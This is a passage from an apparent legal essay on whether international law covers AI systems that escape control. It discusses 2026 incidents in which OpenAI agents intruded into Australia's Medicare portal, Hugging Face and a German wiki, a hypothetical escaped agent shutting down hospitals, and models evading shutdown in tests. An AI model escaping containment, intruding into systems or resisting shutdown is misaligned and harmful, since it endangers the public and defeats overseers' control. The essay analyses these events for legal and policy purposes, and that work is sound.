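### Who should have warned Australia?

Albanese was angriest about the delay, as OpenAI had known of the breach for about a month before it sent the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government received formal notice. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

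International law puts the duty to warn on the host state, so OpenAI did not breach it by staying silent. The United States had to warn Australia only if it knew of a danger that the duty covers. If OpenAI had told an American agency on 12 August, the agency would have had four weeks to pass the news on, and there would have been a familiar argument, based on *Corfu Channel*, that the United States had to do so. The warning would have been useful even though the AI agent had finished its work. Services Australia confirmed in mid-September that the portal was still vulnerable, so anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it all summer.

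A state that does not require reports from its AI developers may never learn enough to have a duty to warn its neighbours. Australia could argue that the lack of a reporting rule is itself a failure of due diligence. That would be its most useful argument for the future, but governments' statements about cyberspace have so far given it little support.

### What could Australia ask for?

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it, offer assurances that it won't happen again if circumstances require, and make reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as acknowledging the wrong or apologizing.

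Compensation would be modest because the measurable loss was mostly staff time. Australia would also have to show that proper American supervision would have prevented the loss. Assurances of non-repetition would be more useful to Australia, which might ask the United States to require developers to isolate their tests and report escapes within a fixed time.

Getting a court to order this would be difficult. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia would need either American consent or a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction. Australia would take a considerable risk by using countermeasures, because it could not be sure that the United States had committed a wrongful act.

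It could ask for information and consultations with much less risk, because neither article 11 of the Commission's articles on prevention nor ordinary diplomacy requires proof of a breach.

### What the governments did

Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he made the breach public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he told OpenAI's Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". The company later apologised. An apology from one state to another might have counted as satisfaction, but OpenAI is a company and owed Australia nothing under international law.

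The government also set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was still adequate. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that it would be very difficult for a prosecutor to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the necessary intent or knowledge. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police did not say that the agent's actions were legal, although HeadTopics reported that they broke no current law.

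On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions by agents. Another suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties and independent safety assessments of models.

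That offence has the same structure as the no-harm rule. Liability depends on what the responsible party did beforehand rather than what it intended, and taking reasonable steps is a defence. But Australia would apply the offence directly to the developer, without having to prove anything about the United States. It might not be able to enforce a penalty against a company with few assets in Australia.

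European regulators also responded to the DseWiki incident. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report such threats immediately, and that the European Commission had received OpenAI's report and begun an inquiry.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that creators are liable for what they build. Thinkable Review reports that he would not let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" for the Hugging Face intrusion. He was speaking about the company's liability and did not say whether the United States owes other countries anything. According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), the Trump administration has resisted calls for international oversight of AI.

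### Why did nobody bring a claim?

As far as is publicly known, no government has accused the United States of breaching international law over any of these incidents, though one may have protested privately.

One explanation is that international law had no rule that applied. Australia's taskforce looked for legal consequences, and the ones made public were all under Australian law. If Albanese's government believed that customary international law already required states to supervise the laboratories on their territory, he passed up a good occasion to say so when he spoke at a UN gathering.

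The other explanation is that the harm was too small, and the relationship with the United States too valuable, to justify a formal accusation. The two countries are close allies, and Cyprus Mail notes that the US government was already criticising Australia over its rules for American technology companies. Accusing the United States over some aggregate statistics would have hurt Australia more than it could have helped. It would also have drawn attention to how Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion and then left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half.

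The second explanation fits the evidence better. A government with a weak case on harm and no proof of what the other side knew will usually keep quiet, whatever it thinks the law is. Silence is good evidence of a legal opinion only when the circumstances call for a protest, and a breach that the victim's prime minister called minor hardly calls for one. If an escaped agent shut down Australian hospitals after Washington had been warned, silence would be strong evidence that no duty exists.

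But the quiet handling of the Medicare breach did not strengthen the law either. Customary law develops partly when states invoke it against one another, and in 2026 the governments with grievances took them to the companies and their own legislatures instead.

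## Would a new legal category fragment the law or fix it too early

The governments with grievances in 2026 could also have called for an international treaty on loss of control. Dias and Sagoo urged caution about AI treaties in general, because negotiators might water down existing standards and the technology might overtake whatever they agreed. These are versions of two older worries. One is fragmentation, the splitting of international law into specialised regimes whose rules and institutions may conflict. The other is premature codification, which means writing rules before anyone knows enough to write good ones.

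### How specialised rules split the law

In the second half of the twentieth century, states created separate bodies of treaty law for trade, human rights, the sea and the environment, and gave several of them their own courts. Some judges and scholars feared that these fields would diverge. The International Law Commission set up a study group on the problem in 2002, and Martti Koskenniemi, who later chaired it, completed its main report in 2006.

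The 2006 report treats most conflicts between special regimes as manageable. When several rules apply to the same matter, interpreters should first try to read them as compatible. If that fails, the maxim *lex specialis* gives priority to the more specific rule, because that rule usually suits the circumstances better and shows more clearly what the states concerned wanted.

A special rule does not normally extinguish the general one. The general rule still guides the interpretation of the special rule, covers whatever the special rule leaves out, and applies again if the special regime breaks down. States cannot contract out of peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide. But the Commission's later list of these norms, which it did not claim was complete, omits the no-harm rule, so a group of states could probably agree to apply a weaker duty among themselves.

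The Commission left aside the question of which court should hear a dispute that falls under several regimes. The MOX Plant dispute shows how much trouble that question can cause. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution. It complained to one tribunal, under a treaty on the north-east Atlantic, that the United Kingdom was withholding information, and to another, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, about pollution. The European Commission objected that because both countries belonged to the European Community, only the Community's own court could decide questions of Community law.

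The Atlantic tribunal rejected Ireland's claim in 2003. The law of the sea tribunal suspended its case the same year, partly to avoid contradicting the European court. In 2006 the European court held that Ireland had broken Community law by suing elsewhere, and Ireland dropped the case. No tribunal ruled on whether the United Kingdom had done enough to prevent pollution.

A treaty on loss of control could create a similar overlap. In the hospital case, the neighbour might have one claim under the AI treaty, another under the no-harm rule and a third under human rights law, each before a different body, and the host state could ask each body to wait for the others. But while Ireland's problem was too many courts, a state with a complaint against the United States over an AI agent would struggle to find even one. A treaty that created a tribunal would therefore probably help such a state more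 than the overlap would hurt it. The drafters could also specify which tribunal goes first.

### Would a weak AI treaty displace a stronger duty?

Suppose an AI treaty gives a host state thirty days to report an escaped agent. An agent escapes from a company in State A, whose officials learn of it the same day and say nothing for four weeks. By then the agent has shut down hospitals in State B. State B cites *Corfu Channel* to argue that a state that knows of a danger must warn those at risk. State A answers that the treaty is the more specific rule and gave it two more days to report.

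When a treaty needs everyone's consent, the least willing government has the most influence on the text, which can weaken the obligations in it. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, describes how vocabulary can have the same effect in military AI. Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, but many policy documents use the term "bias mitigation", which treats an absolute prohibition as a matter of degree. Kgomosotho compares this with terms such as "expanded imminence", which governments coined after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to fit new practices into the law on the use of force. An AI treaty that required states to "manage" the risk of losing control could likewise be read as requiring less than prevention.

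Kgomosotho's main examples come from policy papers and principles, not treaties, so they also count against relying on existing law alone. If governments can weaken a duty by talking about it loosely, refusing to write a treaty does not protect it. Kgomosotho's remedy is for states to examine other new terms as closely as they have examined "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners introduced into the debate on autonomous weapons and that states have argued over for years.

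In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties were *lex specialis* and replaced the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. The Court applied a test from the Commission's work on state responsibility, under which one rule displaces another on the same subject only if there is an actual inconsistency between them or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. It found neither in the climate treaties.

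State A would probably lose under that test. It could have obeyed both rules by warning State B on the first day, so the rules are consistent, and a reporting deadline does not by itself show that the parties meant to abolish the older duty to warn. The result would change if the treaty allowed states to withhold news of an escape for thirty days. That provision would contradict the duty to warn, and the treaty would prevail between the parties. States outside the treaty would keep their rights under customary law.

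The opinion still allows a subtler kind of dilution. The Court said that a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties can be taken to comply substantially with its customary duties too, although this does not settle the matter. It also said that international standards help determine what due diligence requires. State A could therefore accept that customary law still applies but argue that waiting four weeks was diligent, because the world's governments had agreed that thirty days was acceptable.

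By the same reasoning, a treaty can also strengthen customary law. According to the Court, a state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its conduct satisfies customary law. If courts took that approach to AI, a demanding treaty would put pressure even on a major AI-developing country that refused to join. Whether a treaty weakened or strengthened customary law would depend largely on how good the treaty was.

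Drafters can reduce the danger with a clause that preserves other law. Article 18 of the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention leaves obligations under other treaties or custom unaffected. The Council of Europe's AI convention similarly safeguards existing human rights and expressly allows parties to give wider protection. Even without such a clause, a government can protect its position by making a declaration when it joins a treaty. Nauru, Tuvalu and other Pacific island states declared on joining the 1992 climate convention that nothing in it derogated from general international law.

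For loss of control, a useful clause would say that the treaty sets minimum standards, that it does not limit any duty to prevent harm or to warn, and that complying with it does not by itself prove due diligence. With that last provision, State A could hardly use the thirty days as a defence. But the clause could not stop custom from changing. If governments routinely took thirty days and nobody protested, a court might eventually conclude that custom required no more.

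A further reason to spell out how new rules relate to old ones is that principles on military AI can mix up what the law requires, what helps people comply with it and what is merely prudent. Liivoja (2025) found this in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, which compares seven sets of principles from the United States, the United Kingdom, NATO, Singapore and three international processes.

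One of the principles, "governability", is closely related to loss of control. The American and NATO texts, and a political declaration that about 60 states have endorsed, call for the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Liivoja finds no specific rule in the law of armed conflict that corresponds to this. A weapon that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate might break the ban on indiscriminate weapons, because its effects cannot be limited. But a system that tended to fire on its own side would break no rule of that law, even though its army had plainly failed to control it. A binding duty to keep AI systems governable would therefore add something to the law of armed conflict rather than duplicate existing rules.

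### Splitting without a treaty

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a 2024 chapter, Villalobos and Maas think international law on AI is more likely to fragment than to stay unified if states leave it alone, contrary to what the fragmentation warning assumes. They describe a possible future in which the United States and its allies conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with obligations mild enough to preserve their lead. Countries that feel excluded, perhaps led by China, then conclude another treaty that emphasises sharing the benefits of AI and sets strict rules on risk. Each camp would have its own standards and could accuse the other of breaking them. A single broad treaty might prevent this.

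A new regime might also lose its unity, as Villalobos and Maas note, if states join some of a treaty's later additions and not others, with different reservations. The law on anti-personnel mines split in roughly this way. States agreed to restrict mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in 1997 a like-minded group, frustrated with the results, banned them in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban but are bound by the restrictions. The law on mines is fragmented, but it is hard to see who would be better off if the countries that wanted a ban had kept to the weaker rules for the sake of uniformity.

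So the fragmentation objection gives good advice about drafting, but it is a weak reason for having no treaty.

### Is it too early to write the rules?

Article 15 of the International Law Commission's Statute distinguishes codification from progressive development, though only "for convenience". Codification is reserved for fields that already have "extensive State practice, precedent and doctrine". Progressive development means preparing draft conventions on subjects where practice is thinner or that international law does not yet regulate.

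On this definition, drafters could not codify detailed rules on loss of control today, because states have hardly any practice in licensing frontier models or inspecting AI tests. Drafters could only develop new rules, which is legitimate because states may make a treaty about anything they like. But a draft on containment or shutdown would be a proposal that binds governments only once they accept it, and its drafters could not present it as a description of existing duties.

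The argument that custom already covers the risk sits uneasily with the argument that there is too little state practice to codify in a treaty. If custom already specifies what host states must do about AI that might escape, there should be enough practice to write the rules down. The two arguments can be reconciled by separating the general duty to prevent harm, which is old and fairly settled, from its technical content for AI, which is neither. It is premature to fix the technical content, but not to affirm the general duty and say that it applies to AI.

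David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology*, a book from around 1980. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and armies depend on it, and changing course is hard. Villalobos and Maas apply this dilemma to AI and add that multilateral treaties are hard to amend. A bad AI treaty adopted hastily after an incident could remain in place for decades.

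For example, Villalobos and Maas suggest in their chapter that a treaty might prohibit, among other systems, highly advanced AI "that could undertake longer-range planning". By 2026 companies were selling agents to do exactly that. Had states adopted those words two years earlier, they would have had to either outlaw a large part of the industry or read "highly advanced" so narrowly that the ban meant little. A supporter of the ban would say that outlawing such agents is the point, because agents of that kind broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Either way, a precaution that might have been easy to take became very hard within two years, as Collingridge would have predicted.

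Some early rules have remained useful. The Chicago Convention's rule on pilotless aircraft dates from 1944, and in 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use. Both rules describe an outcome, danger to aircraft in one case and permanent blindness in the other, without specifying technical details. Rules on loss of control could do the same, for example by requiring that the people responsible for a system can always stop it. But while doctors can tell whether someone is blind, engineers have no agreed way to verify that a highly capable agent can always be stopped.

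States can also give a rule an expiry date. In 1899 they banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for only five years, partly because nobody knew how aircraft would develop. The risk is that some states may not renew the rule. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, several of the main military powers stayed out.

Waiting to create a new legal category makes sense when the harm in the meantime is bearable and people learn from it. After the Medicare breach in 2026, Australia could look at what had happened and plan better reporting rules. The case for waiting is weakest for the outcome that worries people most, the permanent loss of control over a much more capable system, because there would be no later chance to apply the lesson.

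### General duties first, details later

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention as a way round the dilemma. In a treaty of this type, states first agree on objectives and broad duties and set up a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. They then work out the details in later agreements, usually called protocols. The broad duties bind from the start, but a state can refuse to join a protocol. Applied to loss of control, the convention might oblige each party to take appropriate measures to keep advanced AI systems under human control, and a protocol on testing could follow once engineers knew what to test for. (The Council of Europe's AI convention also has "framework" in its name, but Villalobos and Maas want a separate, worldwide treaty. They consider the Council's obligations mostly redundant with established law.)

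This answers the charge of prematurity fairly well. The objection to it is delay, and Villalobos and Maas supply the evidence themselves.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| UN climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
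| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

The ozone treaties are the encouraging exception, because governments moved quickly from general duties to binding targets. Scientists had just reported the hole over Antarctica, only a few companies made the chemicals responsible, and those companies expected substitutes to become available. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no harmless substitute to sell, and experts disagree about the danger. This makes AI more like climate change, where governments took more than a decade to agree on binding targets.

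The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, thinks the delay is inherent in framework conventions. States choose them because they cannot agree on substance, and they still cannot agree when it is time to write the protocols. Meanwhile, governments can point to the convention as proof that they have acted, and some will treat its minimum duties as the most anyone can ask of them.

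The chapter proposes a hybrid convention. The convention itself would set specific duties on points where states already agree, with some form of verification from the start. For the remaining points, it would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, possibly with deadlines. Access to markets or to the benefits of AI could depend on compliance, which would give reluctant states a reason to join.

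The weak point is the assumption that there is already enough agreement. As evidence, Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and what they see as a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be prohibited. But a government can vote for trustworthy AI without accepting inspectors in its laboratories, and the Trump administration has since resisted international oversight. A duty to negotiate by a deadline also doesn't require states to reach an agreement.

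### One problem at a time

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, takes almost the opposite view. It starts from doubt about whether treaties could or should regulate a technology that may become ubiquitous, and asks which of the problems AI causes are suited to international law at all.

The essay draws on rational institutional design, a political science theory that explains the form of an international institution by the problem states created it to solve. In coordination problems, such as allocating radio frequencies, every state gains from a common rule and has little reason to break it. In other problems, each state gains by breaking the rule while the rest keep it, so the institution needs to monitor states and penalize violations. The essay recommends small regimes for separate problems,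 using methods that worked for earlier technologies, because a narrower subject leaves governments less to bargain over. Its example is armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons.

Loss of control could be a discrete problem in this sense. A treaty that required states to report escapes and warn one another would not need to deal with copyright, jobs or deepfakes. This would partly be a coordination problem, since every government would want to know about an agent heading for its hospitals. Limiting the development of dangerous systems would be much harder, because a state that ignored the limits might gain a lead over its rivals. On this reasoning, states should start with warnings and leave limits until later. But the choice of armed conflict as the most promising field looks optimistic after what happened in Geneva in November 2026.

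### Cyberspace: clarifying the law they had

Russia brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998 and has since pressed for a treaty. The United States and its allies preferred to work out how existing law applied. They feared that a treaty on "information security" would help governments justify censorship. The Western approach has mostly prevailed, except on cybercrime, where states have concluded treaties.

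In 2013 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 another group added a list of voluntary norms. The next group failed to agree in 2017, largely because of disputes over self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Two parallel processes then reached agreement in 2021, and in 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to continue the discussion.

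Academics and practitioners filled in details that the diplomats had left open. The first *Tallinn Manual*, in 2013, dealt with cyber warfare, and the second, in 2017, added peacetime cyber operations and set out 154 rules. The Oxford Process published its first statement in May 2020, during the pandemic, on cyber operations against the health sector. Governments then had specific statements of the law to accept or reject, and many responded with national positions.

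Waiting had benefits here. States avoided a treaty that many of them thought would be worse than none, and they learned where they disagreed. New Zealand could publish a statement in 2020 and a fuller one in 2025, which is much easier than amending a convention. The experts could extend their work from war to peacetime in four years.

But restating the law can also narrow it. The second *Tallinn Manual* accepts due diligence as a binding duty but concludes that it does not require states to take general preventive measures. Prevention is the part of the duty that matters most for loss of control. A group of private experts thus adopted, without any treaty negotiations, the kind of narrow reading that opponents of a treaty fear negotiators would produce. The manual is not binding, but lawyers cite it frequently.

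After more than two decades, governments still disagree on whether cyber due diligence is binding. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments later attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at about ten billion dollars. It is one of the closest precedents for software that causes harm far beyond its apparent target. Most of the governments that blamed Russia condemned the attack without saying which rule of international law it had broken. A treaty might not have prevented NotPetya, because a state willing to attack Ukraine's economy might well have ignored it, but a clearer rule would have made the accusation easier to state.

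### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject in 2013, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles affirming that existing law applies. The states that wanted a treaty had to wait because the parties could not agree on what should follow from that.

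*В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (Newstes.ru, 2021), relaying Reuters, reports that Russia, India and the United States were among the states at the CCW's 2021 review conference that doubted whether a new treaty on autonomous weapons was necessary. A campaigner predicted then that countries such as Austria and New Zealand would start negotiating outside the UN. Five years later, both were still working within the CCW, where they and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the next review conference.

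That conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Treaty supporters arrived in a strong position. A group of governmental experts had reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

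The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) did not agree to open formal negotiations on autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) overstates this as the opening of formal negotiations. The CCW's experts may recommend for or against making the instrument a binding protocol.

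Participants disagreed about how bad this was. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls the mandate a "significant achievement" and says a binding text is still possible, but admits that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called it an "empty agreement". Nakamitsu has a point, since in 2021 the parties had agreed only to keep talking and now they have to produce a text. But the conference did not remove any government's ability to block a treaty in 2028.

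The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, relaying the Guardian, reports that Russia opposes new restrictions because humanitarian law already governs the use of these weapons. Russia is right about which law applies, and the campaigners for a treaty would agree. But Russia concludes that states need do nothing more, and Dias, for one, does not. The legal argument is still sound when a government uses it for its own convenience, but lawyers who make it about AI should expect the governments with most to lose from regulation to repeat that existing law applies and leave out that states still need to act.

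The long discussion was useful. In 2013 diplomats were arguing about weapons that hardly existed, and a treaty written then might have concentrated on humanoid robots and missed cheap drones. By 2026 the experts could agree on elements that described what the weapons do. Even so, Liivoja found in 2025 that none of the seven sets of principles made predictability a separate requirement, although states had often discussed it.

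The drawback of waiting is that the weapons arrived before the rules. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, although outsiders often cannot tell how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Armies that rely on such weapons have more to give up than they had in 2013. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology becomes harder to control once people depend on it, and the problem will be worse in 2028. Negotiations in 2014 might not have produced a treaty that Russia or the United States would join, but the states that wanted one would have been asking armies to give up a weapon they did not yet depend on.

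This record is also relevant to the proposal for a framework convention, because the CCW is one. States adopted it in 1980 as a short general treaty with protocols on particular weapons, and Villalobos and Maas cite it as an example of a framework that bridged political divisions. It produced the ban on blinding lasers within fifteen years. But the same structure has given a few military powers a veto over more than 100 other parties on autonomous weapons. An AI convention that needed consensus for each protocol would risk the same result, so its voting rule might matter more than its list of topics. With majority voting, however, the United States and China might refuse to join because other states could outvote them.

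The International Committee of the Red Cross, in the statement that ABC Color quotes, says that AI systems have shown that they can act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, and that there is no time to lose in setting clear rules for autonomous weapons. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for that concern, but a new CCW protocol would govern weapons and would not cover those incidents. Even if the parties agreed in 2028 on the strongest text that campaigners want, a company could still run the test in the hospital case without violating the protocol.

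## If the law applies, what is still missing?

Suppose the International Court of Justice ruled that the no-harm rule covers escaped AI systems, and that every host state must assess the danger, supervise its developers and warn its neighbours. A critic could accept the judgment and still doubt that it would make the hospitals any safer. States would know their duties to one another, but nobody would have decided when a developer must stop, who may check compliance, or who pays if everyone was careful and a system escaped anyway. The gap argument is most persuasive in this form because it doesn't require the critic to prove that no rule applies.

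### Harm that nobody can repair

In the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1928, the International Court of Justice's predecessor held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". A host state can meet that standard for deleted appointment records by paying to restore them. It could not meet it if people permanently lost control of a much more capable system, and after human extinction there would be no claimant or court. Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because no government can pay more than it has.

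A defender of the sufficiency argument would answer that the duty to prevent harm applies before any harm occurs, and that a court can also act before then. The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures, which protect a state's rights from irreparable harm while a case is pending. It has held since 2001 that these orders are binding. State B could therefore ask for an order postponing the release of a model that evades shutdown.

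The International Court of Justice has tried to restrain a state's use of a dangerous technology before. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Six weeks later the Court ordered France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on their territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and kept testing that summer and the next. It then announced that its atmospheric tests were over. In December 1974 the Court treated the announcement as a binding promise and closed the case.

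The order may have added to the pressure on France, but it did not stop the next test. One more test of an AI system could lead to its permanent escape, and State B would need a court with jurisdiction over State A before it could get an order. The critic is right about this, but a treaty could not reverse a permanent loss of control either. It could only help beforehand, for instance by giving some body the authority to halt a test.

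### When to stop training

State A's officials could not tell from the due diligence standard whether 4 evasions of shutdown in 300 trials required the company to stop training, or whether even one would have been acceptable.

General legal duties often get their technical content from standards set elsewhere. The Chicago Convention leaves most details of air safety to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose standards almost all governments have adopted. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) attributes this wide adoption to article 38 of the convention, which lets a state depart from a standard but requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. The post also warns that technical bodies "can recommend but cannot compel". A defender of existing law could reply that compulsion is less necessary than it seems, because the Court uses international standards to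 decide what due diligence requires. A voluntary standard on containing AI agents could therefore gain legal weight without a treaty.

However, engineers do not yet know how to make one. Diplomats negotiating a treaty would not know how either, so this gap is mainly in engineering.

Law could still specify what a company must do while the engineers are unsure. A regulator might require the company to stop training whenever a model evades shutdown in a test, and to resume only after an independent team has explained why. The rule would be crude, and a company might respond by testing less thoroughly, so the regulator would have to prescribe the tests as well.

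Governments can already stop a company from offering a model. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company then had to disable both. The administration acted over national security, not loss of control, but a host state with that much power over a developer can hardly claim it lacks the means to intervene.

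### Who would check?

No international body can enter an AI laboratory to check whether the company is following the rules. In the hospital case, the neighbour would have to rely on the host state's regulators, who may not want to slow down one of their country's most valuable companies. Due diligence arguably already requires those regulators to inspect, but that duty gives other governments no reason to believe what the regulators report. General international law does not entitle one state to inspect laboratories in another, so foreign inspectors would need the host state's consent, normally given in a treaty.

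An article on Völkerrechtsblog argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. The organisation would model its verification on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, check plant designs and take environmental samples. Its subsidiary bodies would include a "Frontier Model Evaluation Facility".

This proposal is mixed evidence of a gap. Völkerrechtsblog describes the problem as institutional, which fits the complaint that nobody checks, but much of the proposed organisation's work has little to do with loss of control, such as transferring technology to poorer countries and running a shared pool of computing power. A government could support the organisation for those reasons and still think the existing law on escaped agents is adequate. Military AI would be outside the organisation's mandate.

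Miotti wants something narrower and stricter, an international ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Miotti argues that governments could verify a ban because the supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. Large data centres are also visible in satellite images.

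This would help inspectors find sites where a company could train a very large model. It would not show whether the model would resist being shut down, and it would probably miss an agent that had already moved to ordinary servers elsewhere. Miotti also concedes that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. States agreed on a model for stronger inspection powers in 1997, but those powers apply only in states that have accepted them.

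### Who pays?

If the company and the host state both took reasonable care, the hospitals would bear the loss. Even if the company was careless, the hospitals might be unable to prove it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) explains that liability for fault assumes a traceable chain of causes and an identifiable person to blame, while AI systems are opaque and often combine the work of several firms in several countries. Tran criticizes writers on AI for concentrating on preventing harm and neglecting compensation. Compensation could not remedy extinction, but most escapes would probably be more like the hospital case, where the victims survive and have losses to recover.

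The liability rules for civil nuclear power are a possible model. Two treaties from the 1960s, the Paris and Vienna conventions, make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault. They also direct all claims to the operator, so victims don't have to find out which supplier made the faulty part. Under the Paris system, as Tran describes it, compensation comes in three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

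Channelling would work well in the hospital case, because a single company built the agent, ran the test and could have insured itself. Tran finds it harder to apply to AI supply chains in which, say, a small firm builds its product on a foreign developer's model. The small firm may be unable to pay, and Tran thinks deciding where to channel liability is nearly infeasible. That seems too pessimistic for loss of control, since only a few large companies train the most capable systems. But once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it may be hard to identify the operator.

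The compensation available is also small compared with the damage a major accident can cause. Belarus estimated its losses from Chernobyl at 235 billion dollars over thirty years, well over a hundred times what all three layers provide. Governments created these schemes partly for the industry's benefit. American companies were reluctant to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. Tran warns that similar backing for AI could leave the public covering the losses while companies keep the profits.

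A defender of existing law would say that none of this has to start with a treaty. A parliament can make its country's AI developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, and the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss already encourage liability without proof of fault. International organisations can sometimes set up compensation schemes themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Covax offered no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries, including in countries with weak courts.

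That reply is convincing about the company but weaker for victims abroad, who might have to sue in the host state or ask its courts to enforce a foreign judgment. National law also cannot make other governments contribute to a fund. Tran calls for layered arrangements but deliberately proposes no specific institution, so the paper is better evidence that fault-based liability suits AI badly than that governments could agree on a replacement.

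### Chernobyl: a duty to warn and no claim

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a power station in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

General duties already existed at the time of Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union's two days of silence were hard to defend under the duty to warn from *Corfu Channel*. Yet no state brought a claim. Britain reserved its right to bring one, but compensated its own sheep farmers, some of whom remained under restrictions until 2012. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the nuclear liability conventions or accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. Governments with their own reactors also had reason to avoid setting a precedent.

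Instead, on 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two new conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance. The first entered into force a month later.

The notification convention turned the general duty to warn into specific instructions. It applies when an accident at a specified kind of nuclear facility, or during a specified kind of nuclear activity, may release radioactive material across a border in amounts significant for another state's safety. The state concerned must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and say when and where the accident happened and what kind it was. It must then supply further details, such as the likely cause and the weather. A neighbour is entitled to this information without having to prove that anyone was negligent.

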